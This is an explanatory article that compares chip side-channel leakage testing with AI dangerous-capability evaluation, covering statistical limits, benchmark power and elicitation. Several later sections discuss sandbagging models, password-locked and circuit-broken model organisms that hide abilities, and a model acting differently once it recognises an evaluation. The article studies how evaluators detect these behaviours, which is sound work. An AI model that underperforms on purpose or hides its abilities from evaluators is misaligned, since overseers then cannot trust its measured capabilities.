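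For example, suppose a test with 10,000 traces measures a difference of 0.03. The t-value is 1.5, so the chip passes at the 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, which includes leaks of the size that Whitnall and Oswald exploited, so the data do not rule out a usable leak. If a test with a million traces measured a difference of 0.001, the interval would run from about −0.003 to 0.005, and the tester could rule out a leak of 0.04.

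Bache and colleagues say their method avoids false negatives because it is robust to noise in the measuring equipment. Noise generally widens a confidence interval, so poor equipment should lead to an inconclusive result instead of an undeserved pass. They tried the method on a protected implementation of AES and report that it needs no extra measurements and little extra computation.

However, a confidence interval can show only that a leak is smaller than some limit, not that it is zero. The intervals must also be wider when there are many readings. With 10,000 traces, each interval would extend about 0.08 to either side for 95% confidence in all 1,400 readings at once, compared with 0.04 for a single reading. An interval for the average also does not rule out leaks that affect only the spread.

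Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task. Researchers often report "no significant difference" between people with and without the model, which could just mean that the study was too small to detect one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends running an equivalence test instead, which can show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. It also recommends enough participants for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

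### Putting a limit on a model's success rate

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi present a statistical test for a more limited claim, that a model's success rate is below a stated limit.

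The test is one-sided and reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, whereas in a leakage test the starting assumption is that the chip is sound. The tester rejects the assumption about the model only if it succeeds so rarely that the results would be unlikely if the assumption were true, so a tester with too little data cannot conclude that the rate is below the limit.

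The simplest case is a model that fails every time. If its true success rate is p, it will fail n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit U is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures, U is 2.95%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. Outside AI safety, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same calculation to put an upper limit on how often software misreads critical fields in financial documents.

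| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | 22% | 99% |
| **100** | 3.0% | 90% |
| **299** | 1.0% | 74% |
| **2,995** | 0.1% | 5% |

Running many trials is expensive when the task is long. AISI completed 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network. If the model had failed all 12, AISI could have concluded only that the model's success rate was probably below 22%. Running the test 2,995 times would cost about $500,000 at $168 a run, the median cost of the model's successful runs.

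The highest success rate a tester should accept depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. After 100 failures, a success rate of 2.95% is still consistent with the data, and at that rate an attacker with another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance. The tester therefore has to base the limit on an assessment of the threat, not on the test results.

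A tester who clears a model only if every attempt fails will also reject some models whose success rates are well below the limit. A model with a true success rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still succeed at least once in 2,995 attempts about 26% of the time. The tester can allow one success, but then needs about 4,740 attempts to support the same limit.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, based on the established sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be at the limit and at some lower rate, and stops once the evidence clearly favours one of them. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Supporting a 0.1% limit still requires at least 2,995 straight failures, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would fail every trial in a shorter run more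 than 5% of the time. The saving is therefore relative to a plan that fixes more than 2,995 trials in advance.

Testing for several capabilities takes even more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this, including Bonferroni. With 20 capabilities, an overall risk of 5% and a 0.1% limit, each capability would need 5,989 straight failures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that Bonferroni can hide real risks and recommends lenient corrections. The two positions are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. A stricter test makes danger harder to establish in an uplift study that assumes the model has no effect, but it makes safety harder to establish in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test.

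A reanalysis of published data showed that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings. These evaluations reported that a capability was absent, but had not shown this at the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Benchmarks that suit common harms but not rare ones

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) did similar calculations for eight public test suites. Most of these suites test how a model responds to harmful requests rather than what it can do, but the statistics are the same. If a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts, it has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. On the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, the chance is still 12%.

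The suites are much better at detecting common harms. At a true rate of 1%, a tester needs only 299 prompts to keep the risk of missing the harm below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a tester is trying to determine whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a perfect score on AdvBench multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by nearly 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same score multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

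Larger benchmarks become impractical when harms are very rare. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative maximum. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 trials with no harm could not double the odds that the rate is half as high. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, but argues that evaluators who suspect one is should look for other kinds of evidence.

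### What the numbers assume

The calculation treats every trial as independent. Suppose testers let a model try each of 100 tasks 30 times, and all 3,000 attempts fail. The calculation then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the model's success rate. But if the model lacks a fact that a task requires, it will probably fail all 30 attempts at that task for the same reason, so the extra attempts add little information.

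Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 190, and the limit is about 1.5%. The correction is an approximation, but correlation between attempts makes a result of no successes weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would give.

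Published results do not always give enough detail to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, and for four of the prompts at least one response was worse than a fixed refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were that bad. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would see one.

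Independence is an even greater problem when the tester is a person who adapts to the model. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. To run another, someone has to start again without knowing what happened the first time.

The tasks tested also have to represent the tasks of concern. NIST's AI 800-3 guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Even the second measure does not indicate how well the model would do on different kinds of task, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on Irregular's challenges showed.

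A test that finds nothing raises the same problem as coverage in chip testing. Kaur shows that without an assumption connecting the test tasks to real use, a perfect score places no limit on the rate of harm in use, because all of the harm could come from situations the test almost never samples. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, examine when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a claim about the whole family. They find that when a claim must hold in several environments at once, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

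Finally, the calculation holds elicitation fixed. It bounds the success rate of a model with particular prompts, tools and computing budget, under particular scoring rules. Thousands more trials of GPT-4 Turbo with its original tools would have produced a more precise estimate of its 5% success rate on software flaws, but would not have shown that it could reach 71% with better tools.

Kaur's formula shows why more trials do not help. Let q₁ be the chance that the testers' procedure produces a success if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance if it does not. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the capability change by a factor of:

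[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If the elicitation is so weak that a capable model would fail as often as an incapable one, q₁ equals q₀ and the fraction is 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the odds stay the same no matter how many times the model fails.

A few trials can be enough if the procedure reliably distinguishes capable models from incapable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrative examples, a team succeeds with 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success with 10% of incapable ones. A single failure by this team divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. The rate of false successes matters too. If the team wrongly reported success with 85% of incapable models instead, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

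To estimate q₁, testers need to measure how often their procedure brings out the capability in a positive control, a model known to have it. The unprotected programmable chip in the 2011 TVLA trials was in effect a positive control, because its results showed how weak the protected device's tests were. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure brings out the capability in them.

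A positive control is useful only if it resembles the model under test. A method that reliably brings out a capability in a cooperative model may fail with one that behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. In that case, the measured q₁ is too high, and the formula gives too much weight to the failures.

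## How far results depend on the evaluator's skill

A leakage test with good theoretical error rates can still pass a leaking chip if the tester sets it up badly. Supporters of leak detection say it still requires less expertise than an attack. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) list among TVLA's advantages that testers need no specialised knowledge of attacks. Goodwill (2015), in *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) for Side Channel Analysis in Conformance Testing*, contrasts the method with traditional attack testing, which requires knowledge of the particular algorithm.

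This is true of the statistics, because the t-test is the same for every cipher and a computer can run it. But the tester first has to measure the chip well enough for a leak to appear in the traces.

### How a leaking chip can pass

Goodwill, the first author of the 2011 TVLA proposal, later warned about this problem in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* (2017). Goodwill says that TVLA requires "signal finding", which may be "a new evaluation skill". The tester has to work out where on the device, and at which frequencies, the cryptographic operation is visible. Goodwill wants manufacturers to help by supplying circuit diagrams, measuring points and a trigger signal to time the recording.

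Some of the mistakes on Goodwill's list are simple, such as a disconnected wire, an amplifier left off, or a probe that moved. Others happen in the processing. If the chip's timing varies and the tester does not line up the traces, the leak spreads across many readings. If the tester miscounts the operations by one, each trace gets its neighbour's label. When fixed and random inputs come in random order, these wrong labels are no better than chance, and the difference between the two groups disappears. All of these mistakes produce low t-values, just as a secure chip would.

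Goodwill's remedy is to calibrate the setup by showing that it can detect leakage from something unprotected, usually the chip's input or output. The encrypted output works well because chips generally do not protect it and it "leaks a lot". TVLA's main test ignores the beginning and end of the encryption, where the input and output appear, so the tester can use those parts of the trace for calibration. If the chip masks its inputs and outputs too, the tester may have to switch off a countermeasure to get a signal. Goodwill advises readers to beware of TVLA results reported without this calibration.

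### What a better setup can find

A calibration signal shows that the equipment can detect a large leak, but the equipment may still miss a small one. Merino Del Pozo and Standaert measured one programmable chip with four setups in *Getting the Most Out of Leakage Detection*. The chip ran PRESENT, a small cipher, and masked its data by splitting each value into three random parts. With the masking off, the simplest setup showed a clear leak after 10,000 traces, so it would have passed Goodwill's check. With the masking on, it found no leak in a million traces, while the other three setups found one.

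The masking had removed any difference in the average readings, and what remained was a difference in their spread or in how lopsided their distribution was. The researchers looked for both, first with the usual fixed-versus-random test and then with a newer version that compares two fixed inputs:

| Setup (a million traces per test) | Fixed versus random inputs | Two fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
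| **Oscilloscope without an amplifier** | Nothing | Lopsidedness |
| **Amplifier on the circuit board** | Lopsidedness | Lopsidedness and spread |
| **External amplifier, wider filter** | Lopsidedness | Lopsidedness and spread |
| **External amplifier, narrower filter** | Lopsidedness, with about a third as many traces | Lopsidedness and spread |

The choice of test mattered even more when the researchers added noise to the chip. They used the best setup and recorded 100 million traces, which took 20 hours. The fixed-versus-random test found no leak, even after they tried several fixed inputs. The test with two fixed inputs found a leak after about 60 million traces.

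The newer test has this advantage because it doubles the gap between the groups on average, not because its operator is more skilled. By Whitnall and Oswald's formula, doubling the gap should cut the number of traces needed to a quarter, and Merino Del Pozo and Standaert measured a reduction of about that size with two of their setups. A standard could adopt the newer test, but the choice of amplifier and filter is harder to prescribe because it depends on the chip.

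In *Towards a Better Understanding of Side-Channel Analysis Measurements Setups*, Bellizia, Udvarhelyi and Standaert tried 108 combinations of probe, clock speed, supply voltage and sampling rate on each of two devices running AES. On a programmable chip, 44 of the 108 combinations gave no usable information about the targeted key byte, even with 4 million traces. The slowest sampling rate accounted for 36 of these failures. On a small processor, which leaked much more, only six combinations failed.

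The two devices also needed different clock speeds. The signal was clearest at the slowest speed on the programmable chip and at the fastest on the processor. Bellizia and colleagues' rule of thumb for both is to use the highest speed at which successive clock cycles are still easy to tell apart. A tester can follow this rule without knowing any attacks, but has to be able to read a trace.

### When laboratories disagree

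Differences between evaluators can change a verdict. *SCA Evaluation and Benchmarking of Finalists in the NIST Lightweight Cryptography Standardization* (Mohajerani, Beckwith and colleagues, 2023) collects results from several laboratories that volunteered to test protected designs during a NIST competition to choose a cipher for small devices. A laboratory at George Mason University found signs of leakage in versions of the ciphers Ascon, Elephant and Xoodyak after 1.5, 2.7 and 3.2 million traces, respectively. A laboratory at Graz University of Technology tested designs listed under the same names with 10 million traces each and found no signs of leakage.

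The developers corrected some designs during the competition, so the two laboratories may not have tested identical versions. To avoid this problem, Mohajerani and colleagues tested a single Xoodyak design, which had a known flaw in its masking, in three setups with the same type of board and the same inputs. The t-value crossed the threshold after 1.3 million traces in one setup, 1.6 million in another and 8.7 million in the third. A laboratory that stopped at 5 million traces would have failed the design with the first two setups and passed it with the third.

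Someone who chose equipment by resolution alone would have picked the worst of the three setups. The slowest setup had the finest resolution, at 15 bits per reading. The fastest used 10 bits and the lowest sampling rate, but it was the only one that took its readings in step with the chip's clock.

Test laboratories had seen the need for judgement earlier. In a presentation, InfoGard Laboratories (2015) said that a TVLA pass or fail "out of context" was too simplistic. It proposed regular talks between industry, regulators and laboratories to agree on how to interpret the results.

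### Calibration on reference devices

ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2020), which ISO/IEC confirmed as current in 2025, partly addresses this problem by setting out how to calibrate the equipment for tests under ISO/IEC 17825. The laboratory tests "artefacts", reference devices that leak by a known amount, and adjusts its equipment until those built to pass do pass and those built to fail do fail. The two kinds can differ only slightly in how well they are protected, so the check is much stricter than looking for a large leak in the chip's output. Merino Del Pozo and Standaert's simplest setup might well have failed it.

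The stated aim is to avoid calling a device secure when the measurement equipment was too poor to find the leak. Calibration should prevent this mistake when the fault is in the equipment itself, and it lets two laboratories compare their results. It would probably have narrowed the gap between the three setups used by Mohajerani and colleagues.

Calibrating the equipment on an artefact cannot guarantee that the tester then measures the real chip equally well. The tester must still place the probe, line up the traces and match each one to the right data. ISO/IEC also notes, for example, that an artefact may supply a clock signal that the equipment can synchronise with, while the chip under test does not. The equipment then performs worse on the chip than it did during calibration.

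Laboratories can make some of the remaining skilled work routine. ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2019), the first part of the same series, describes "cartography", in which the tester measures at many positions and maps the results instead of guessing where to put the probe. Certification by detection therefore needs experts in measurement rather than experts in attacks. Measurement mistakes are easier to catch, because a bad amplifier will show up in a test on a reference device, while no check will reveal an attack that the tester failed to think of.

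### Elicitation as a skill

Elicitation is the equivalent of signal finding for AI models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on model organisms with hidden abilities. The researchers could unlock these abilities with a password, so they could tell how much each method had recovered.

Some of the models were ordinary password-locked ones. Others had extra training, called circuit-breaking, which made the hidden ability harder to reach. The researchers tried prompting, fine-tuning (further training) and activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers. The results depended on the task:

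| Task | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice questions** | Prompting, on both kinds of model | Steering |
| **Writing code, circuit-broken model** | Fine-tuning | Prompting and steering |

A tester who had practised only on multiple-choice questions could have concluded that good prompts are enough, and so missed the circuit-broken model's ability to write code. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has the necessary access.

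Their testers knew that the ability was there, so they had reason to keep trying after a failure. Evaluators of a new model don't know whether an ability is there, so they have to decide when to stop. That decision may depend more on experience than using any single technique does.

### Recovering ability through attention heads

The same techniques can work very unevenly on different models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, worked with four open-weight models of 20 to 70 billion weights that had instructions to answer badly. Their own method intervenes on a small share of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.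 In the last two columns, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over five runs:

| Model | No elicitation | Five solved examples in the prompt | Light fine-tuning | Attention-head method, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-24B** | 24 | 16 | 65 ± 5 | 71 ± 3 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 27 | 73 | 57 ± 11 | 70 ± 1 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 47 | 51 | 60 ± 6 | 64 ± 4 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 17 | 20 | 74 ± 12 | 77 ± 2 |

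Putting solved examples in the prompt worked best for Qwen, but it lowered Mistral's score below what it got with no elicitation. Fine-tuning was more reliable across models, but its results varied a lot from run to run. They varied most with full fine-tuning of Qwen on four examples, which averaged 77% on school science questions with a standard deviation of 32 points. A tester who ran it only once could have got a score far below that average. With 16 examples, the average rose to 92% and the standard deviation fell to about one point.

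The attention-head method was the most consistent. A simpler version that only switches heads off lowered the models' honest scores by at most 1.25 points. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested it on four password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, and it did better than fine-tuning on three.

The study has several limits. The researchers say they have not established a causal link between the changes they measured inside the models and the sandbagging. All the models sandbagged because they had been instructed or trained to, and the main tests were multiple-choice. The method also requires comparing a model's honest behaviour with its sandbagging behaviour. For the password-locked models, the researchers roughly approximated the honest behaviour with a prompting technique that already recovered part of the ability. An evaluator whose prompts recover none of the ability may be unable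 to make this approximation.

### Whether evaluators can outdo attackers

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. This is demanding because an attacker needs only one route to harm, so evaluators must find every route an attacker could use.

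The usual reply to doubts about evaluators' skill is that a well-funded team can outperform a lone attacker. Redwood Research assumes this when it proposes using 100 contractors as stand-ins for terrorists. Barnett and Thiergart accept it for amateurs with few resources but doubt it for nation states, which have money and specialists of their own. Nation states' real abilities are also classified, so evaluators cannot easily tell what standard they would have to meet.

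However, Barnett and Thiergart think that if a model is no better than a capable state's own experts, the state may find it easier to do the work directly than to spend a lot of effort on elicitation. They expect this to change once models exceed human abilities or make attacks possible on a much larger scale.

Money and expertise also don't guarantee good elicitation. The team that scored only 5% with GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws had developed the benchmark, so it presumably understood the subject well. But it lacked a better way of working with the model, which an attacker could have found too. The reply is most convincing when the evaluators have something that attackers cannot get, such as permission to fine-tune the model, and weaker when it relies only on their talent.

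Later models may narrow the gap. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that models trained to act as agents could depend less on specialised tools, which would make their abilities easier to elicit, though they call this prediction very uncertain. Easier elicitation would help attackers as well as evaluators, but an evaluator's failure to elicit an ability would be less likely to come from a poor choice of tools.

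### The UK institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute has tried to make elicitation depend less on who does it. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. Two teams of unequal skill could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

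The institute addresses this with a checklist that all its teams use. Before an experiment, researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They keep the material used to develop a method separate from the test questions, so that a high score does not come from having seen the answers. They look for and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat it.

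The checklist covers the more intuitive parts of the work only as "evolving norms" developed by a working group of practitioners. It should catch simple faults, such as a model failing because a tool is broken, but it is less likely to produce a new idea like the one that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. A checklist standardises what testers do, whereas chip testing uses artefacts to check whether testers get the right answer. Model organisms could provide a similar check for elicitation, although so far they mostly have abilities that someone deliberately hid.

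AISI also varies the effort on purpose, using elicitation experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget could achieve. This makes Barnett and Thiergart's condition easier to apply, because the evaluators can say which attackers they have matched instead of claiming to be better than all of them.

### A different kind of skill

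Like TVLA, signal-based tests of models could reduce the expertise an evaluator needs. An evaluator can add noise to a model's weights, or compare its internal activity with that of another model, without being a biologist or a hacker. But the evaluator still needs access to the model's internals and enough experience to choose a signal and interpret it.

Niyigaba and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on which internal signal an evaluator uses to choose the attention heads to switch off. They tested two signals on nine sandbagging models, switching off the same number of heads each time. In seven models, the two scores were within about 7 percentage points of each other. Of the other two models, one scored 4% with one signal and 37% with the other, and the second scored 37% and 87%. An evaluator who had used only the weaker signal on those two models would have badly underestimated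 them and could not have detected the mistake from the result.

Interpreting the signals also takes skill. In the auditing game, the blue team's probes had identified one of the sandbagging models, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on the result. Chip testers can resolve such doubts by testing their equipment on a reference device, but AI evaluators have no agreed reference models for internal signals. A signal-based test therefore currently requires expertise in the signal instead of expertise in the dangerous task, and outsiders find expertise in the signal harder to check.

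## Whether a detectable capability is a usable one

A laboratory can detect a leak with very high statistical confidence even when an attacker could not use it. The simplest case is a leak of data that was never secret. An attacker often knows or even chooses the message that a chip encrypts. If the chip's power use depends on that message, a t-test will show a large difference, but the attacker learns nothing new.

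A leak of secret data can be useless too. In the usual attack on AES, the attacker guesses one byte of the key at a time and checks the 256 possibilities against the traces. This is practical near the start of the encryption, where each internal value depends on a single key byte. By the end of the first round, each value depends on at least four key bytes, which means about 4 billion guesses. A round later, it depends on all sixteen, which would take 2¹²⁸ guesses, far too many to try.

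Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert, in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*, point out that detections of harmless leaks are true positives statistically and false positives only for the purpose of the test. They worry less about these detections than about missed leaks, because harmful leaks usually accompany the harmless ones when a tester examines the whole encryption, and because a more demanding targeted test can tell the two apart. The first reason is probably weaker for a well-protected chip, where the harmless leaks may be the only ones left.

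### Chips that pass and can still be broken

Detecting a leak normally takes fewer traces than attacking it, because the test has to tell only two groups of traces apart, while an attacker who wants a key byte has to tell 256 possibilities apart. But *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) shows that passing the test with a certain number of traces can be a very poor guide to whether a chip will resist an attacker who has no more than that.

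Standaert's example is a masked chip that splits each secret bit into four or more random bits, called shares, and processes them all at once. The chip uses one unit of power for each share that is 1, so the total is even if the secret bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. If the measurement has almost no noise, an attacker can recover the bit from a single power trace.

The t-test needs far more data because masking makes the averages equal. To find a difference, the tester first has to take each reading's distance from the average and raise it to a power equal to the number of shares. A few extreme readings then dominate the result, so the tester needs many traces to get a stable average. The table applies Whitnall and Oswald's formula to a chip of this kind with no noise at all, using a 5% significance level and 95% power:

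| Number of shares | Traces needed to detect the leak | Traces needed to read the bit |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | About 140 | 1 |
| **8** | About 18,000 | 1 |
| **12** | About 2.5 million | 1 |

A laboratory that stopped at 100,000 traces, the ISO standard's level 4, would probably pass the chip with twelve shares. In Standaert's simulations, with a little noise and a stricter threshold, four shares required a couple of hundred traces, and the number grew exponentially as shares were added.

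According to Standaert, the t-test assumes that the attacker will also estimate averages, which is a poor strategy when there is little noise. With more noise, estimating averages becomes a good strategy, so the test becomes a better guide. In a noisier simulation with four shares, detection took about 10 million traces, and the information in each trace implied that recovering the secret would take more than a million.

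Standaert therefore recommends the t-test for the narrower job of finding how many shares an attacker would have to combine, and says the tester should measure the noise separately. The warning applies mainly to chips with many shares, and most testers had used TVLA on chips with few. Standaert did not accuse any laboratory of misusing it. In a 2018 talk on the paper, he called evaluations that rely only on detection "risky" and said that a result of no detection is very hard to interpret.

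Noise is one reason an attack can need less data than detection. Another is that the standard test examines each moment of the encryption separately, while an attacker can add up small amounts of information from many moments in the same trace. A chip may leak too little at any one moment for the test to detect and still leak enough in total for an attack to succeed.

Moradi, Richter and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test*, a test that compares how often each reading occurs in the two groups, not just the averages. On the noise-free chip with twelve shares, it would probably find the leak within a few dozen traces, because no reading occurs in both groups. They advise testers to run it alongside the t-test and to treat it as a warning if the χ2-test needs fewer traces. That pattern suggests the chip has too little noise or a physical flaw that undermines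 the masking. The χ2-test may lose its advantage when the tester has to combine readings from several moments.

### Measuring how hard a leak is to exploit

In *A Novel Framework for Explainable Leakage Assessment*, Gao and Oswald address whether a detected leak is useful to an attacker. They measure how exploitable a leak is by how much of the cryptographic key an attacker would have to guess at once.

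The tester records traces under many different keys and, for each moment of the encryption, fits an equation that predicts the reading from the key. For a key with only two parts, K₁ and K₂, the full equation would be:

reading = β₀ + β₁K₁ + β₂K₂ + β₃K₁K₂

The tester estimates the β values from the traces. If the full equation predicts the readings significantly better than β₀ alone, the chip leaks at that moment. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the readings depend on the key.

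The tester then tries equations that use fewer key bytes. If an equation with two key bytes works as well as one with all sixteen, an attacker needs to consider only 65,536 combinations, and the leak is exploitable. If no equation with few bytes is good enough, the leak is real but this kind of attack can't exploit it. Finally, the tester identifies the bytes involved and builds an attack on them to confirm the result.

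Gao and Oswald demonstrated the method on a masked version of AES running on a 32-bit processor. It found more key-dependent moments in the first round of the encryption than TVLA did. They chose one that depended on at most two key bytes, identified those bytes, and built a successful attack on them. TVLA alone would have shown only that the chip leaked somewhere.

The method works only if the tester can change the key, which a finished product may not allow. If the chip processes its shares one after another, the tester has to combine the readings beforehand, as with TVLA. The final attack proves that the leak is usable, but Gao and Oswald say it is not necessarily the most efficient one, so the number of traces it takes doesn't show how few a better attacker would need. The framework also can't classify a leak that the tester never detects.

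In *The Mysteries of LRA*, Long, Ou and colleagues credit Gao and Oswald with making it practical to interpret detection results. But they also show that regression, the statistical technique behind the method, gives unreliable estimates in side-channel work if the data are not varied enough for the number of terms in the equation. Random noise can then look like a real effect, and a tester could misjudge how much of the key an attacker has to guess.

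### Knowledge that does not reach the answers

AI evaluators have no measure like the size of the key guess, so they can't calculate how much work it would take to turn a signal into a usable ability. They can measure whether information inside a model appears in its answers, and researchers have studied this mainly with probes.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may succeed by learning the task from its own training examples instead of reading something the language model had already computed. To check for this, they proposed a "control task", in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe. If the probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones, the information is more likely to come from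 the model. The random-weights check on BERT instead tests whether the model's training made a difference.

A probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it when it writes an answer. *Inside-Out* measured this gap for factual knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers had each model answer every question 1,000 times, and added the correct answer to the model's answers if it was missing.

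The researchers defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The scores could come from the model's outputs, such as how likely it was to give each answer, or from a probe on its internal activity. They trained the probe on separate questions and made sure that these did not give away the facts in the test. The probe therefore could not have learned the answers itself, which addresses part of the 2019 criticism.

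The probe showed more knowledge than any outside measure for all three models. The gap averaged 40% relative to the best outside measure, but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Much of the variation depended on how the researchers questioned the model. The best outside measure came from showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was true. This worked especially well for Llama, which could recognise many answers it was unlikely to give.

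For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9%, the model never gave the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. It never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe gave that answer the highest score.

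The study also shows how much of this knowledge someone could use. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the researchers used the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 answers, and to 32.0% when they also added the correct answer to the list. A user who trained a similar probe could get the first improvement. The second, larger one is available only to someone who already has the correct answer in a list of candidates and needs help picking it out.

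A user attempting a dangerous task might sometimes find conflicting instructions and want the model to identify the right ones. An evaluator who tests only whether a model can produce an answer would miss this use. However, *Inside-Out* covers only single facts and small models. The gap between detectable and demonstrated capability may be larger or smaller for tasks that require many connected steps, and the study can't show which.

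### From parts of a task to the whole

Evaluators often test long tasks in parts because complete successes are rare. If a model has a 10% chance of passing each of four stages, it will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. A tester would need about 30,000 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. The tester starts the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates.

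*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and found that its estimates were steadier than those from simply repeating the whole task, but biased. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 test as evidence that milestones can understate a model's success on the full task.

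In an extreme example of theirs, a model finds a good strategy in one run out of ten, and with that strategy it always passes both stages of a task. When the stages are tested separately, the model passes each one 10% of the time, so the milestone estimate for the whole task is 1%. The model's true success rate is 10%, because the runs that pass the first stage are the same ones that pass the second.

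The method can also overestimate a model's capability. A prepared state usually lacks the mistakes the model would have made in reaching it. Passing every stage from a clean start therefore does not demonstrate that the model can complete the full task, where its own earlier errors might cause it to fail.

Milestones remained in use despite these problems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends them for tracking gradual improvement, which a pass-or-fail result would hide. This purpose is less demanding because a developer can see that a new model gets further than the last one without knowing the exact probability that it will finish the task.

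Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examined what a tester can conclude when a model fails at every milestone. They found that this depends heavily on what happens to the model's progress after a failure. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of passing each of four stages and get 100 attempts, each at a single stage. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but nearly 2% if it keeps the stages it has passed.

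The same test result can therefore support very different claims. Suppose a model fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the tester wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. By a formula that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive, these results support that claim for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress. Someone who uses a model for a long project can usually save the work, so the lower number is probably more relevant to misuse.

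Both numbers rest on the strong assumptions that the model cannot skip a stage or find another route, and that its chance of passing a stage in real use never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The model in the two-stage example violates the second assumption, because it is certain to pass the second stage once it has passed the first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the milestone test does not check this assumption.

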